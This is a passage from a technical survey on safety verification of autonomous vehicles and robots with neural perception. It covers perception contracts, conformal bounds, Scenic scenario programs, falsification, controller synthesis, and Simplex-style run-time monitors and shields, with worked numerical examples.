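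Simulations supported the boundary, with all 30 landings in the accepted conditions meeting the requirement and eight of ten in the rejected conditions violating it. The algorithm returned a counterexample for a second set of starting positions, and all 30 simulated landings from those positions failed. A racing drone gave similar results with a much weaker contract. Only 72.4% of the sampled reports conformed to that contract, but the drone flew safely in all 20 simulations inside the accepted conditions and failed in 19 of 20 outside them.

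The safety theorem requires every report to conform to the contract, but only 98.6% of the roughly 30,000 reports from the 30 successful landings did, which is about 14 violations per landing. The landings succeeded anyway, probably because the aircraft's motion smooths out brief errors, but the theorem doesn't cover this. One of the 30 landings did leave the computed reachable set.

In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) extend perception contracts from staying safe to converging on a target. They replace the invariant with a Lyapunov function and again search for the environments in which the guarantee holds.

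### Correcting reports with a contract

A contract says which reports a true state can produce. While the car is driving, the question is the reverse, since the software has the report and doesn't know the state. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, therefore turn the contract around. For a report $z$, they take all the states that could have produced it,

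$$M^{-1}(z) = \{x : z \in M(x)\}$$

and let the controller act as if the riskiest of them were true. If a report of 40 m to the car ahead can arise at any true distance from 34 to 43 m, the controller acts on 34 m. They prove that this keeps the system in its invariant under two main assumptions: the network conforms to the contract, and any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

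Tests of the method in a driving simulator covered 54 cruise-control scenarios, which combined three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe when neural networks detected the lane and the car in front. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe. It also made those drives 2.8% longer on average, so it did not work by simply stopping the car.

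In all 12 remaining failures, the true state was outside the set that the method had inferred. Another neural network, trained on 5,000 pairs of states and reports, had predicted this set, rather than the researchers deriving it from a verified contract. On new data, the predicted set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

The failures were also spread unevenly across the three controllers, with nine for one, three for another and none for the third. The training data came from drives with a single safe controller. A different controller takes the car through different states, so the network receives different images, which may explain part of the pattern.

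### What a sample can establish

Every safety claim so far has the form "if the network conforms, the system is safe", and the evidence that the network conforms comes from a sample. Popular accounts can obscure this. Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* reports Mitra, a co-author of all these studies, as saying that one can prove numerically that the uncertainty of a network's output stays within bounds, which is a stronger claim than the 2023 paper on perception contracts makes.

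Li and colleagues attach a statistical guarantee to their conformance score. If $n$ independent samples give a score of $\hat p$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true rate $p$ satisfies

$$p \ge \hat p - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For the landing system, with $n = 40{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the deduction is 0.9 percentage points. But the inequality assumes a contract fixed before the samples were drawn, and the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples it uses to score it. Scoring the contract on a fresh sample would fix this. A harder problem is that $p$ is a rate per report, for states and environments drawn from a distribution the researchers chose. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading such a figure as the probability that the system is safe.

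Conformal prediction gives a bound on the perception error over a whole run. One takes the largest error from each of $N$ recorded runs, sorts these $N$ numbers, and uses the one at rank $\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the bound. If the next run comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the $N+1$ possible ranks, so it exceeds the bound with probability at most $\alpha$. With 1,500 runs and $\alpha = 0.05$, the bound is the 1,426th smallest of the recorded maximum errors. The argument requires no assumptions about how the network works.

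One bound for all states is wasteful when errors are concentrated in a few places, such as the corners of a racetrack. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, divide the states into regions, give each region its own bound, and divide $\alpha$ among the regions. Let $H(x)$ be the bound for the region that contains $x$, and $v_k$ the perception error at step $k$. Their guarantee for a run of $T$ steps is

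$$\Pr\big[\,\forall k \le T : \; \lVert v_k \rVert \le H(x_k)\,\big] \ge 1 - \alpha$$

This is in effect a perception contract in which $M(x)$ contains all reports within $H(x)$ of the true value. Geng and colleagues pass $H$ to a reachability tool, and the resulting sets contain the entire run with the same probability.

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the claim is that a new run of the same length stays inside the computed sets with probability at least 95%. This probability is an average over runs, so runs from a particular starting state could leave the sets much more often. It is also an average over possible collections of recorded runs, and an unlucky collection can give a bound that is too low. In the experiments, the share of new runs within the bounds was sometimes slightly below 95%.

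The main assumption is that the recorded runs and the new one are independent draws from one distribution. They must share a controller, a distribution of starting states and a distribution of perception errors, which in practice means the same mix of weather and lighting. The plant model must also be right, and the runs used to choose the regions must be separate from those used to set the bounds. Geng and colleagues blurred their test images to simulate a change in conditions, but they also blurred the images in the runs used to set the bounds. The blur was new to the network, but the bounds already accounted for it, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the weather changes after calibration.

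They compared their method with bounds that vary over time instead of by region. One test was Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In this version, a network estimates the car's position from images. Over 90 steps, using seven regions reduced the total width of the reachable sets from 5.51 to 4.36, but the computation took 256 hours instead of 48. For a small racing car with a laser scanner, the area of the sets fell only slightly, from 2.469 m² to 2.456 m², and the guaranteed distance from the walls rose from about 20 to 21 cm.

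A failure rate of up to one run in 20 is far too high for a system that carries passengers, and lowering it takes a lot of data. The rank in the formula exists only if $N$ is at least $1/\alpha - 1$, so a bound of one failure in a million runs needs at least 999,999 recorded runs. If seven regions share $\alpha$ equally, each region needs about seven million runs. All the runs would have to come from the system's operating conditions, with one fixed version of the network and the controller.

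Even so, state-dependent bounds are gaining acceptance as a way to write specifications. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) cites them as an example of what a contract between perception and the rest of the software could contain. It proposes that the contract list the conditions it assumes, and that the perception component report "unknown" when those conditions fail. The conditions must then be described precisely enough to check, and Markov models of perception error and scenario languages such as Scenic are meant to provide such descriptions.

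## Specifying the environment and its probabilities

Even in the successful landings that Li and colleagues simulated, about one report in 70 broke the perception contract. Some researchers take such errors for granted and specify something else. They ask engineers to write down which situations the system will face, how likely each one is, and how often the system may fail. With $D$ for a probability distribution over situations, $\varphi$ for a temporal-logic formula and $\delta$ for the tolerated failure rate, the property is

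$$\Pr_{s \sim D}\big[\text{the run that starts from } s \text{ satisfies } \varphi\big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

This is a property of the whole system, so specifying it doesn't require defining what it means to read an image correctly. Missing a pedestrian in one image may do no harm if the network finds her in the next. The hard part is specifying $D$, because nobody has a formula for the images a camera will record, but people can describe scenes.

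### Scenic

Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2018), in *Scenic*, introduced a programming language for such descriptions. A Scenic program lists the objects in a scene, and any of their features can be random. The whole program therefore defines a probability distribution over scenes, and a simulator turns each scene into an image. This program puts a broken-down car in the way:

```
import gtaLib
param weather = Discrete({'RAIN': 3, 'CLEAR': 1})

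gap = (10, 40)
tilt = Uniform(-1, 1) * (20, 70) deg

ego = Car
stalled = Car ahead of ego by gap,
    facing tilt relative to ego
other = Car on visible road

require (distance from stalled to other) < 15
require[0.5] gap < 20
```

The library `gtaLib` contains the roads and cars of the video game Grand Theft Auto V. It rains in three quarters of the scenes. The ego car, which carries the camera, stands at a random point on a road and faces along it. The stalled car is 10 to 40 m ahead, turned 20 to 70° to one side, and a third car must be within 15 m of it. The last line is a soft requirement that the sampler enforces with probability 0.5, so the gap is under 20 m in at least half of the scenes.

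To produce a scene, the sampler draws all the random values and then checks the requirements. By default, objects must fit inside the permitted area (here, the road), must not overlap, and must be visible from the ego car. If the ego car is placed just before a bend and the gap is 35 m, the stalled car may end up in a field, in which case the sampler discards the scene and starts again. Before drawing anything, it also rules out positions that cannot work, such as points too close to the edge of the road for a car to fit. Fremont and colleagues needed at most several hundred attempts per scene, which took a few seconds. If a program's requirements contradict each other, the sampler never finishes.

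They tested the language on squeezeDet, a network that draws boxes around cars in images. They trained the network on 4,000 images from very general programs, then tested it on images from programs narrowed to sunny noons and rainy midnights. Precision, the share of the network's boxes that match a real car, was 85.7% at noon and 72.8% at midnight. Recall, the share of real cars that it finds, hardly changed, at 94.3% and 92.8%. Rain and darkness mostly made the network report cars that were not there, an error that would more often make a vehicle brake needlessly than miss an obstacle.

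In another experiment, the researchers replaced 250 of 5,000 training images from an existing dataset with scenes in which one car partly hid another, because the network did badly on such scenes. Precision on these scenes rose from 62.8% to 68.9%, averaged over eight training runs, and performance on ordinary images stayed the same.

They also looked for the cause of one mistake, in which the network counted one car as three. By varying one feature of the scene at a time, they found that the car's closeness to the camera mattered and the background did not. When they replaced a tenth of the original training images with close-up cars, precision on the general test set rose from 82.9% to 87.4%, while recall fell from 92.7% to 91.6%. These results all come from single images from a game, and none shows whether a car would have crashed.

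A crash takes time, and the original language described single moments. *A Customizable Dynamic Scenario Modeling and Data Generation Platform for Autonomous Driving* (2020) presents a version in which objects also have behaviours. The following one would make a harsher test for cruise control than a lead car that brakes at a fixed moment:

```
behavior BrakeWhenClose():
    try:
        do FollowLaneBehavior(target_speed=30)
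    interrupt when (distance from self to ego) < 25:
        take SetBrakeAction(1.0)
```

The car follows its lane until the ego car comes within 25 m, then brakes fully. *Scenic* (2020), a later paper on the language, adds ways to combine several scenarios into one. *ScenicRules* (2026) pairs Scenic programs with multi-objective driving specifications, and generates common scenarios from a short list of manoeuvres and relative positions. Language models can also draft Scenic programs, as *David vs. Goliath* (2025) explores. Scenic has a formal semantics, so *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) treats a program as a precise model of the environment, as $D$ must be.

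### Searching a scenario for violations

A scenario defines which runs can happen, and a temporal-logic formula defines which of them are acceptable. A falsifier can then look for an unacceptable run. With a camera in the loop, a blind search is hopeless, because a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, narrow the search for an emergency braking system as follows:

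1. Replace the image classifier with an imaginary one that is always right, and find the starting speeds and distances from which the car violates the property anyway.
2. Replace it with one that is always wrong, and find the starts from which the car is safe anyway.
3. Keep the starts that are safe with the perfect classifier and unsafe with the wrong one. Dreossi and colleagues call them the region of uncertainty.
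4. Generate images only for this region, and look for ones that the real classifier gets wrong.
5. Simulate the complete system around those errors, and check whether any of them leads to a violation.

The first three steps need no images. For example, suppose that a car brakes at 8 m/s² as soon as it recognises a stationary car ahead, doesn't brake otherwise, and must stay at least 5 m away for 4 s. The starting distance then decides whether the classifier matters at all:

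| Speed | Unsafe with any classifier | Region of uncertainty | Safe with any classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | under 11 m | 11 to 45 m | over 45 m |
| 20 m/s | under 30 m | 30 to 85 m | over 85 m |
| 30 m/s | under 61 m | 61 to 125 m | over 125 m |

Misclassifying an image of a car 100 m away is harmless at 20 m/s but not at 30 m/s. Counting a classifier's errors on a test set would treat the two cases alike.

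For the fourth step, Dreossi and colleagues described each image with three numbers: the other car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They spread 1,000 points evenly over this space, drew the corresponding pictures on a desert road, and ran two image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, on them. AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road. Inception-v3 did better, but it missed one car almost as close to the camera as the space allowed, even though it recognised the cars in similar pictures. Random testing could easily miss such an isolated error.

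Setting the three numbers by hand is a special case of what a Scenic program does, and Fremont and colleagues have since made Scenic the environment language of the VerifAI toolkit. Finding a violation can still take many simulations. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) presents a method that fits differential equations to existing runs, computes the input that should lower the robustness value most, and tries only that input on the real system. If the input doesn't produce a violation, the method adds the run to the data and fits the equations again. On the competition's benchmarks, this took orders of magnitude fewer experiments than methods that don't model the system's motion.

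### Designing a controller around known error rates

A falsifier shows that a failure can happen but not how often. For a limit on frequency, engineers can use probabilistic computation tree logic, which puts a probability on a temporal formula. For a robot that has to finish a journey, one might require

$$P_{\ge 0.9}\,[\,\neg\mathit{collision}\;\,U\;\,\mathit{done}\,]$$

In words, the robot avoids collisions until it is done, with probability at least 0.9. The logic can also express expected totals, such as the average journey time.

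Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, generate controllers that meet such requirements even though the perception network makes mistakes. Their method, DeepDECS, relies on checks that are fast enough to run on every output of the network. One check passes if the network's confidence, after calibration, is at least 0.8. Another passes if the network is locally robust at that input. Passing doesn't make an answer right, but it makes a right answer more likely. The method has three stages:

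1. Run the network and the checks on a test set, and split the examples by which checks they pass. With $n$ checks there are $2^n$ groups. In each group, count how often the network reports each class for each true class.
2. Write a Markov chain, a model with a fixed probability for each move from one state to another, of the system with perfect perception. Then replace each perfect observation with a report and a set of check results, drawn with the measured probabilities.
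3. Search for controllers that act only on the reports and check results, discard those that violate the requirements, and keep the ones that offer the best trade-offs among the rest.

Their first case study is the robot. At each waypoint, a network predicts whether another moving agent is on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to go on or wait. With the confidence check alone, the 49,000 test examples gave these counts:

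| True situation | Report | Check passed | Check failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision course | Collision course | 2,302 | 2,786 |
| Collision course | Clear | 180 | 353 |
| Clear | Collision course | 1,266 | 8,447 |
| Clear | Clear | 25,095 | 8,571 |

When the way is clear, the network is right 95% of the time if the check passes and 50% of the time if it fails.

A simplified environment with two states, "collision course" and "clear", shows how a controller can use this. The example assumes that the other agent is always nearby, that it is on a collision course a quarter of the time, as in the paper's model, and that the state is drawn independently after each wait. Bayes' rule then gives the risk, meaning the probability of a collision course, for each kind of report. For example, the probability that the agent is on a collision course and the report is "clear" with a passed check is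 $0.25 \times 180/5{,}621 = 0.008$. The probability of getting the same report when the state is in fact clear, weighted by how often that state occurs, is $0.75 \times 25{,}095/43{,}379 = 0.434$. The risk after such a report is therefore $0.008/0.442$, or 1.8%.

| Report | Check | How often | Risk of collision if the robot goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Passed | 44% | 1.8% |
| Clear | Failed | 16% | 9.6% |
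| Collision course | Failed | 27% | 46% |
| Collision course | Passed | 12% | 82% |

If the robot goes on every "clear" and waits otherwise, it collides in 3.9% of cases and waits 0.65 times on average. The requirement allows collisions in 10% of cases, so the robot can wait less. A controller that ignores the check can also go on 20% of the "collision course" reports, which cuts the average to 0.46 waits. A controller that uses the check can instead go on 38% of the "collision course" reports whose check failed and on none of the others. It collides as often as the controller that ignores the check, but waits 0.41 times on average.

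In the full study, Calinescu and colleagues varied each of the controller's probabilities in steps of 0.1 and checked every combination with PRISM, a tool that computes probabilities for Markov models. For comparison, they designed controllers as if the network were always right. Only two points on that trade-off curve met the 90% requirement.

The second case study is a system that keeps drivers attentive in a car that mostly drives itself. A network classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive, and the controller chooses among eight combinations of visual, acoustic and haptic alerts. Over a 45-minute drive, the expected risk score must be at most 100 and the expected nuisance score at most 6,000. None of the controllers designed for a perfect network met both limits, but DeepDECS found controllers that did. Synthesis took five hours on five processors, and running both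 checks took about 110 ms per prediction.

Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding a check never makes the best available controller worse, because a controller can ignore a useless check. Adding a second check brought much smaller gains than adding the first.

### Separate error rates for separate conditions

A single table of error rates for all conditions can be misleading. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) studies TaxiNet, a Boeing network that helps an aircraft follow the centreline of a taxiway. The network estimated the aircraft's heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones, so the paper uses a separate table and Markov chain for each lighting condition.

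A scenario here is a condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps, such as 20 steps in the dark. Two quantities summarise it: $b(s)$, the probability of failing during the scenario after starting in state $s$, and $A(s,s')$, the probability of ending it in state $s'$ without having failed. For one scenario followed by another, the failure probabilities are

$$b_{12} = b_1 + A_1 b_2$$

The aircraft either fails in the first scenario, or completes it in some state and fails from that state in the second. Computing the summaries for TaxiNet took 80 s, and analysing any sequence after that takes little computation.

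Failure means being more than 8 m from the centreline or more than 35° off its direction. The aircraft starts near the centreline and roughly parallel to it with probability at least 90%. The worst-case failure probabilities are:

| Light | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

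The single table gives a figure ten times too high for a bright day and just over half the correct figure for the dark.

If nobody knows the order of the scenarios in advance, a proof rule can still bound the probability of failure. Suppose that whenever the probabilities of the starting states satisfy a condition $\phi$, the system fails in each scenario with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and that if it does not fail, the probabilities of its states at the end satisfy $\phi$ again. Then the probability that the system fails during $k$ scenarios, in any order, is at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$. Watson and colleagues proved this for TaxiNet in bright light with $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The bound soon becomes too loose to be useful, rising from 9.6% after ten scenarios to 63% after a hundred.

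The same rule exposed a weakness in a simulated racing car. For tracks made of straights and right turns, $\varepsilon$ could be as low as 0.13, but with left turns it was 0.74. On straights alone it was zero, so the car is safe on them for any length of time. Watson and colleagues warn against taking their percentages literally because the models are coarse; TaxiNet's has only five positions and three headings. The comparison between conditions is more informative. Zheng and colleagues want descriptions of perception components to include error rates that depend on the scenario.

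### Wrong distributions and rare events

The Markov models assume that the chance of an error depends only on the current state and conditions, not on whether the network was wrong a moment ago. Suppose a network misses a stopped car in one image out of ten, and the car can still brake in time if any of the next five images reveals the obstacle. With the same error table, the network misses the car in all five images once in 100,000 encounters if the errors are independent, but once in ten if a single cause, such as low sun, makes it miss the car in all five together.

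The assumed mix of situations matters as much. Watson and colleagues give figures for an aircraft that taxis entirely in bright light or entirely in the dark. With these figures, the overall bound for the same aircraft and network is 8.2% if one trip in ten is dark and 29% if half are.

Rare failures need very large samples, even when the distribution is right. If a system fails with probability $p$, then $n$ independent trials all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. After $n$ successes, one can rule out, at 95% confidence, every $p$ for which this probability is below 0.05. Since $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$, the remaining values satisfy approximately

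$$p \le \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if a system runs n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Li and colleagues' 30 successful landings are therefore compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%. Showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, and testing would have to start again after a change to the network. Bounds from conformal prediction require many samples for the same reason.

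The bound also applies only to trials like the ones in the sample. In Prebet and colleagues' highway study, 1,000 test runs without a crash put an upper bound of about 0.3% on the second network's crash rate in similar traffic. That bound does not cover the starting states that the verifier picked.

Scenic can partly reduce the number of tests needed, because an engineer can simulate 3,000 encounters with a broken-down car instead of waiting for one to appear. If all go well, the failure rate in such encounters is at most about 0.1%. If only one trip in 10,000 includes such an encounter, these failures affect at most about one trip in ten million. But the frequency of breakdowns has to come from road data, the simulator has to be realistic, and the calculation leaves out every danger that nobody thought to write a Scenic program for.

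Researchers who specify the environment can reply that every other method also depends on a distribution but usually leaves it unstated. A training set implies one, but nobody can work it out by looking through millions of images. A Scenic program is short enough for a road-safety expert to notice that it contains no cyclists. When squeezeDet did badly on rainy nights, Fremont and colleagues could see from their program that it made rain less likely than sunshine. An engineer who learns that more trips take place in the dark can put the new share into the TaxiNet calculation without collecting new images. These are good reasons to write the distribution down, but the numbers in it may still be wrong.

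Calinescu and colleagues accept that their guarantees hold only for the assumed operating conditions. Their example is an outdoor vision system trained in summer that then has to work in snow. They propose adding a monitor that detects when the system has left the assumed conditions and restarts the synthesis with new data.

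## Enforcing a property at run time instead of proving it of the network

A monitor can detect unfamiliar conditions, as Calinescu and colleagues propose, and can also immediately take control away from the network. If it always does so in time, the network needs no specification.

The main argument for run-time enforcement is that it can be used with networks too large to verify. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) note in *Synergistic Simplex* that verification does not scale to the large networks in current self-driving software. A monitor checks only the current state and the network's latest command, so the check is the same whether the network has a hundred parameters or a hundred billion. Engineers can retrain or replace the network without redoing a proof. The monitor can also catch faults that a proof about a mathematical function leaves out, such as a frozen operating system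 or an attacker who changes the commands.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is Simplex, which Crenshaw (2008) traces to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. It combines a powerful controller that nobody has verified, a simple backup controller that somebody has, and a decision module that chooses between them. With a neural controller, it works as follows:

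1. The network receives the current state and proposes a command.
2. The decision module works out where this command could take the system before the next check.
3. If the backup could still keep the system safe from all of those states, the command goes to the plant.
4. Otherwise, the backup takes over.
5. The network regains control once the system is well away from danger.

The switching condition rests on an invariant of the backup. Let $R$ be a set that contains no unsafe states and that the system never leaves while the backup $b$ drives. Let $\mathrm{Next}(x,u)$ contain every state the system can pass through before the next check if it receives the command $u$ in state $x$. With $N$ for the network, the plant receives

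$$
u = \begin{cases} N(x) & \text{if } \mathrm{Next}(x, N(x)) \subseteq R\\ b(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

A system that starts in $R$ therefore stays in $R$, because either the check has shown that the network's command keeps it there or the backup is in control. This argument doesn't depend on how $N$ works.

VerSAILLE requires a solver to show that the network chooses acceptable commands in every state of the invariant, while in Simplex, software checks one command in one state at a time. Engineers using Simplex still have to write the property, model the plant and find $R$, but they don't have to prove anything about the network.

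### When a car has to brake

Suppose a car travels at 30 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and the backup brakes at $B = 6$ m/s². The car needs $30^2/(2 \cdot 6) = 75$ m to stop. More generally, $R$ contains the states in which the gap $d$ is at least $v^2/(2B)$.

Switching at 75 m would be too late. If the software checks every $T = 0.1$ s and the network can accelerate at up to $A = 2$ m/s², the car could move closer and speed up before the next check. The network may therefore keep control only if

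$$d \;\ge\; vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B} \;=\; 3 + 0.01 + 76.0 \;=\; 79.0 \text{ m}$$

The first two terms are the distance the car covers before the next check, and the third is its braking distance from the higher speed. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same condition for a train that must stop before a given point.

If the network keeps the car at 30 m/s and the gap is 90 m at the first check, the gap at the next checks is 87, 84, 81 and 78 m. At 78 m, the backup controller brakes and the car stops 3 m short of the obstacle. With a threshold of 75 m, the network could keep control at 75.5 m and accelerate for 0.1 s, leaving a gap of 72.5 m when the car needs 76 m to stop. The car would hit the obstacle at about 6.5 m/s. These figures assume that the readings are current and the brakes act instantly. Every further 0.1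 s of delay adds about 3 m to the stopping distance.

### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built Simplex for a real pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm to keep a pole upright at its end. The main controller was a network with 128 hidden neurons, and the backup was a linear formula. For $R$, they used the ellipsoid $x^T P x < 1$, where $x$ contains two angles and their rates of change. The backup took over when $x^T P x$ reached 1 and kept control until $x^T P x$ fell below 0.1, so that the two controllers did not alternate rapidly.

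In the run they describe, a hard push led the network to drive the pole towards instability. The backup took over, steadied the pole and returned control to the network. But their monitor checks only the current state, without the look-ahead that the proof requires. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this, explaining that computing time was limited, that the ellipsoid lies well inside the region from which the backup can recover, and that leaving out the look-ahead never caused a problem in their tests.

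They also simulated an attack on a rover in a corridor about 20 m long. The attacker raised the network's speed limit from 1 to 2 m/s, but could not reach the monitor, which ran in a separate part of the computer. The monitor capped the speed whenever the rover got too close to a wall, and the rover finished the course without hitting anything.

### Shielding

Simplex hands control to the backup for a while. A shield instead checks each command and replaces only the unsafe ones, which interferes less. For the car, replacing $A$ in the formula with the acceleration that the network actually requests gives a separate limit for each command:

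| Requested acceleration (m/s²) | Smallest permitted gap at 30 m/s (m) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79.0 |
| 0 | 78.0 |
| −3 | 76.5 |
| −6 | 75.0 |

At 78.5 m, the shield would reject full acceleration but let the car hold its speed.

For systems without such a formula, *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that computes the shield. Its example is a game in which a player has to keep a ball bouncing. The player can try to hit the ball every 0.1 s, but a hit works only when the ball is at least 4 m up, and the ball loses a random share of its speed each time it bounces on the ground.

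The tool divides all combinations of position and velocity into cells and discards those in which the ball has stopped. It then discards every cell from which no action is certain to lead to a remaining cell, and repeats this step until there are no more cells to discard. In each remaining cell, the shield permits only the actions that are certain to lead to a remaining cell. A learning program can then search for a strategy with few hits, choosing only among permitted actions.

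The result is weaker than a proof because the tool finds out where an action leads by simulating it from sample points in each cell, which can miss a rare outcome. Brorholt and colleagues suggest using statistical tests on simulated runs to check whether the approximation is accurate enough.

### Monitors derived from a proof

The train condition avoids sampling because it comes from a proof in differential dynamic logic, as do the envelopes for cars and aircraft. Its weakness is that engineers must assume the worst case for anything they do not know. If the car's brakes might achieve only 4 m/s², the backup must take over at 117 m instead of 79 m. If the engineers assume 6 m/s² and the road allows only 4 m/s², a car that starts braking at 78 m hits the obstacle at about 17 m/s.

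Feng and colleagues therefore let the monitor learn while the system runs. The proof leaves the unknown quantity, such as the slope of the track, as a symbol with an upper or lower bound. The monitor starts with a conservative bound and tightens it as measurements come in. Because measurements are noisy, each tightening has a small chance of being wrong, and the software stops tightening when these chances add up to a preset limit. The system is then guaranteed to stay safe with a probability of at least one minus that limit.

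They trained controllers for several simulated tasks with no shield, with a fixed shield and with an adaptive one. In one task, a train carries goods up and down a hill. In another, an aircraft has to avoid an intruder that may or may not be following collision-avoidance advice itself. The figures are averages, and the return is the total reward, which is higher for better performance:

| Task | Shield | Crashes in training | Crashes in testing | Return |
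|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | None | 110.7 | 1.3 | 8.3 |
| Train | Fixed | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Train | Adaptive | 0 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Aircraft | None | 987 | 25 | 6.7 |
| Aircraft | Fixed | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Aircraft | Adaptive | 0 | 0 | 6.6 |

The fixed shield reduced the return by about a third in both tasks. The adaptive shield recovered about half of that loss for the train and nearly all of it for the aircraft. The allowed failure probability was 0.001 for the train and one in ten million per encounter for the aircraft. These simulations met the assumptions of the proof, so they don't test what happens when the model is wrong.

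The method also requires experts. The case studies needed 32 proofs, of which 27 were automatic or nearly so. Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced user of KeYmaera X could complete each of the other five in under an hour.

### Guards around foundation models

The case for run-time enforcement is strongest for foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data. Examples include language models and models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes earlier filters that enforce collision avoidance on a robot model's actions without changing the model.

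In their research agenda, Zheng and colleagues put Simplex around the whole chain of perception, reasoning, planning and control. The model may output any command, but its commands reach the plant only while the monitor finds that the conditions for safe operation hold. They combine the two kinds of intervention. A shield corrects single unsafe actions, and a verified controller takes over when an assumption fails or uncertainty grows too large. Depending on the machine, this controller might brake, hover or continue at low speed.

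The agenda reports no experiment with this design and acknowledges the design's limits. Some properties depend on hidden states or future behaviour that no monitor can observe. Some thresholds, such as the maximum acceptable uncertainty, have to come from testing, and Zheng and colleagues stress that such thresholds are not formal guarantees. They also warn that if perception leaves a pedestrian out of the system's description of the scene, later reasoning can be wrong about the street even if it is correct about that description.

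### Where the monitor gets its information

A pedestrian that the network fails to detect is a problem for every monitor in this section. The braking formula needs the distance $d$ to the obstacle, which a network estimates in many cars. If the estimate may be up to 5 m too long, the monitor can allow for this by raising the threshold from 79 to 84 m. This correction doesn't work when the network misses an obstacle altogether, because that error has no known bound.

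Experiments can hide this difficulty by relying on external sensors. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026), a small racing car with a safety filter completed ten laps without a collision, while the same controller without the filter had three collisions in its first lap. But the car's position came from external motion-capture cameras, because the estimate from its own laser scanner drifted at higher speeds. The result is evidence that the filter works, but it doesn't show that the car could have driven safely with its own sensors.

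One solution is to base the monitor on simpler sensing than the network uses. The rover's monitor uses only laser distance measurements and has no learned component. Bansal and colleagues do the same for a car, using a geometric algorithm that finds obstacles in laser scans. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance $x$ if the obstacle's height is at least $kx + b$, where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This gives a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away, so it does not cover a child running into the road.

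### The price of caution

A monitor that has little information must brake often. Bansal and colleagues measured this in 60 simulated drives, ten for each of three systems in each of two situations. To imitate a network that misses an obstacle, they replayed commands recorded on an empty road.

With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the unguarded network crashed in all ten drives, and neither guarded system ever crashed. With the obstacle in the next lane, where it was harmless, the unguarded network completed all ten drives. The older of the two guards, which ignores lanes, completed only one, because it kept making emergency stops and a full stop ended the drive. The new guard completed seven, because it uses the network's own lane detection and usually just releases the throttle for obstacles in the next lane.

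The new guard thus depends on a network again. Bansal and colleagues prove that it keeps the original guarantee, which covers only faults in obstacle detection, as long as neither the lane detector nor the obstacle detector uses the other's output. They add that a car with faulty lane detection is in danger anyway. This is reasonable, but if both detectors fail, the new guard can be riskier than the old one. Both detectors use the same camera images and laser scans, so a single cause such as sun glare could affect both at once.

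The guard can also send the missed obstacle to the planner and let it plan again before the backup applies the brakes. In a separate simulation of an obstacle in the car's lane, 29 of 39 drives reached their destination with this method.

The effect of shielding on a controller's return depends on the task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) reports that on one cart-and-pole task, the shielded controller was always safe but earned a return of 30.7, while a method that only penalises unsafe behaviour earned 171.0 and was safe 81% of the time. On Mountain Car, the shielded controller was safer and also earned a higher return, 91.3 against 73.2.

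### Systems without a safe fallback

A backup controller can usually stop a car, although even this is unsafe if a lorry is close behind, but it can't stop an aircraft in flight. In Bak and Tran's encounter between a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, a backup limited to the same turns as the networks would do no better than they did.

A fallback can itself be hard to make safe. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that inspects underground mines and, if it loses its signal, retraces its path and lands. On the way, it could hit people or equipment, and in the worst case cause an explosion, so the engineers also had to analyse the safety of the return flight.

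For other machines, the difficulty is finding a large enough $R$. The recovery-based shielding study calls this an open problem for complex systems that make and break contact with their surroundings, as a walking robot does. With a small $R$, the backup takes over so often that the network rarely controls the machine.

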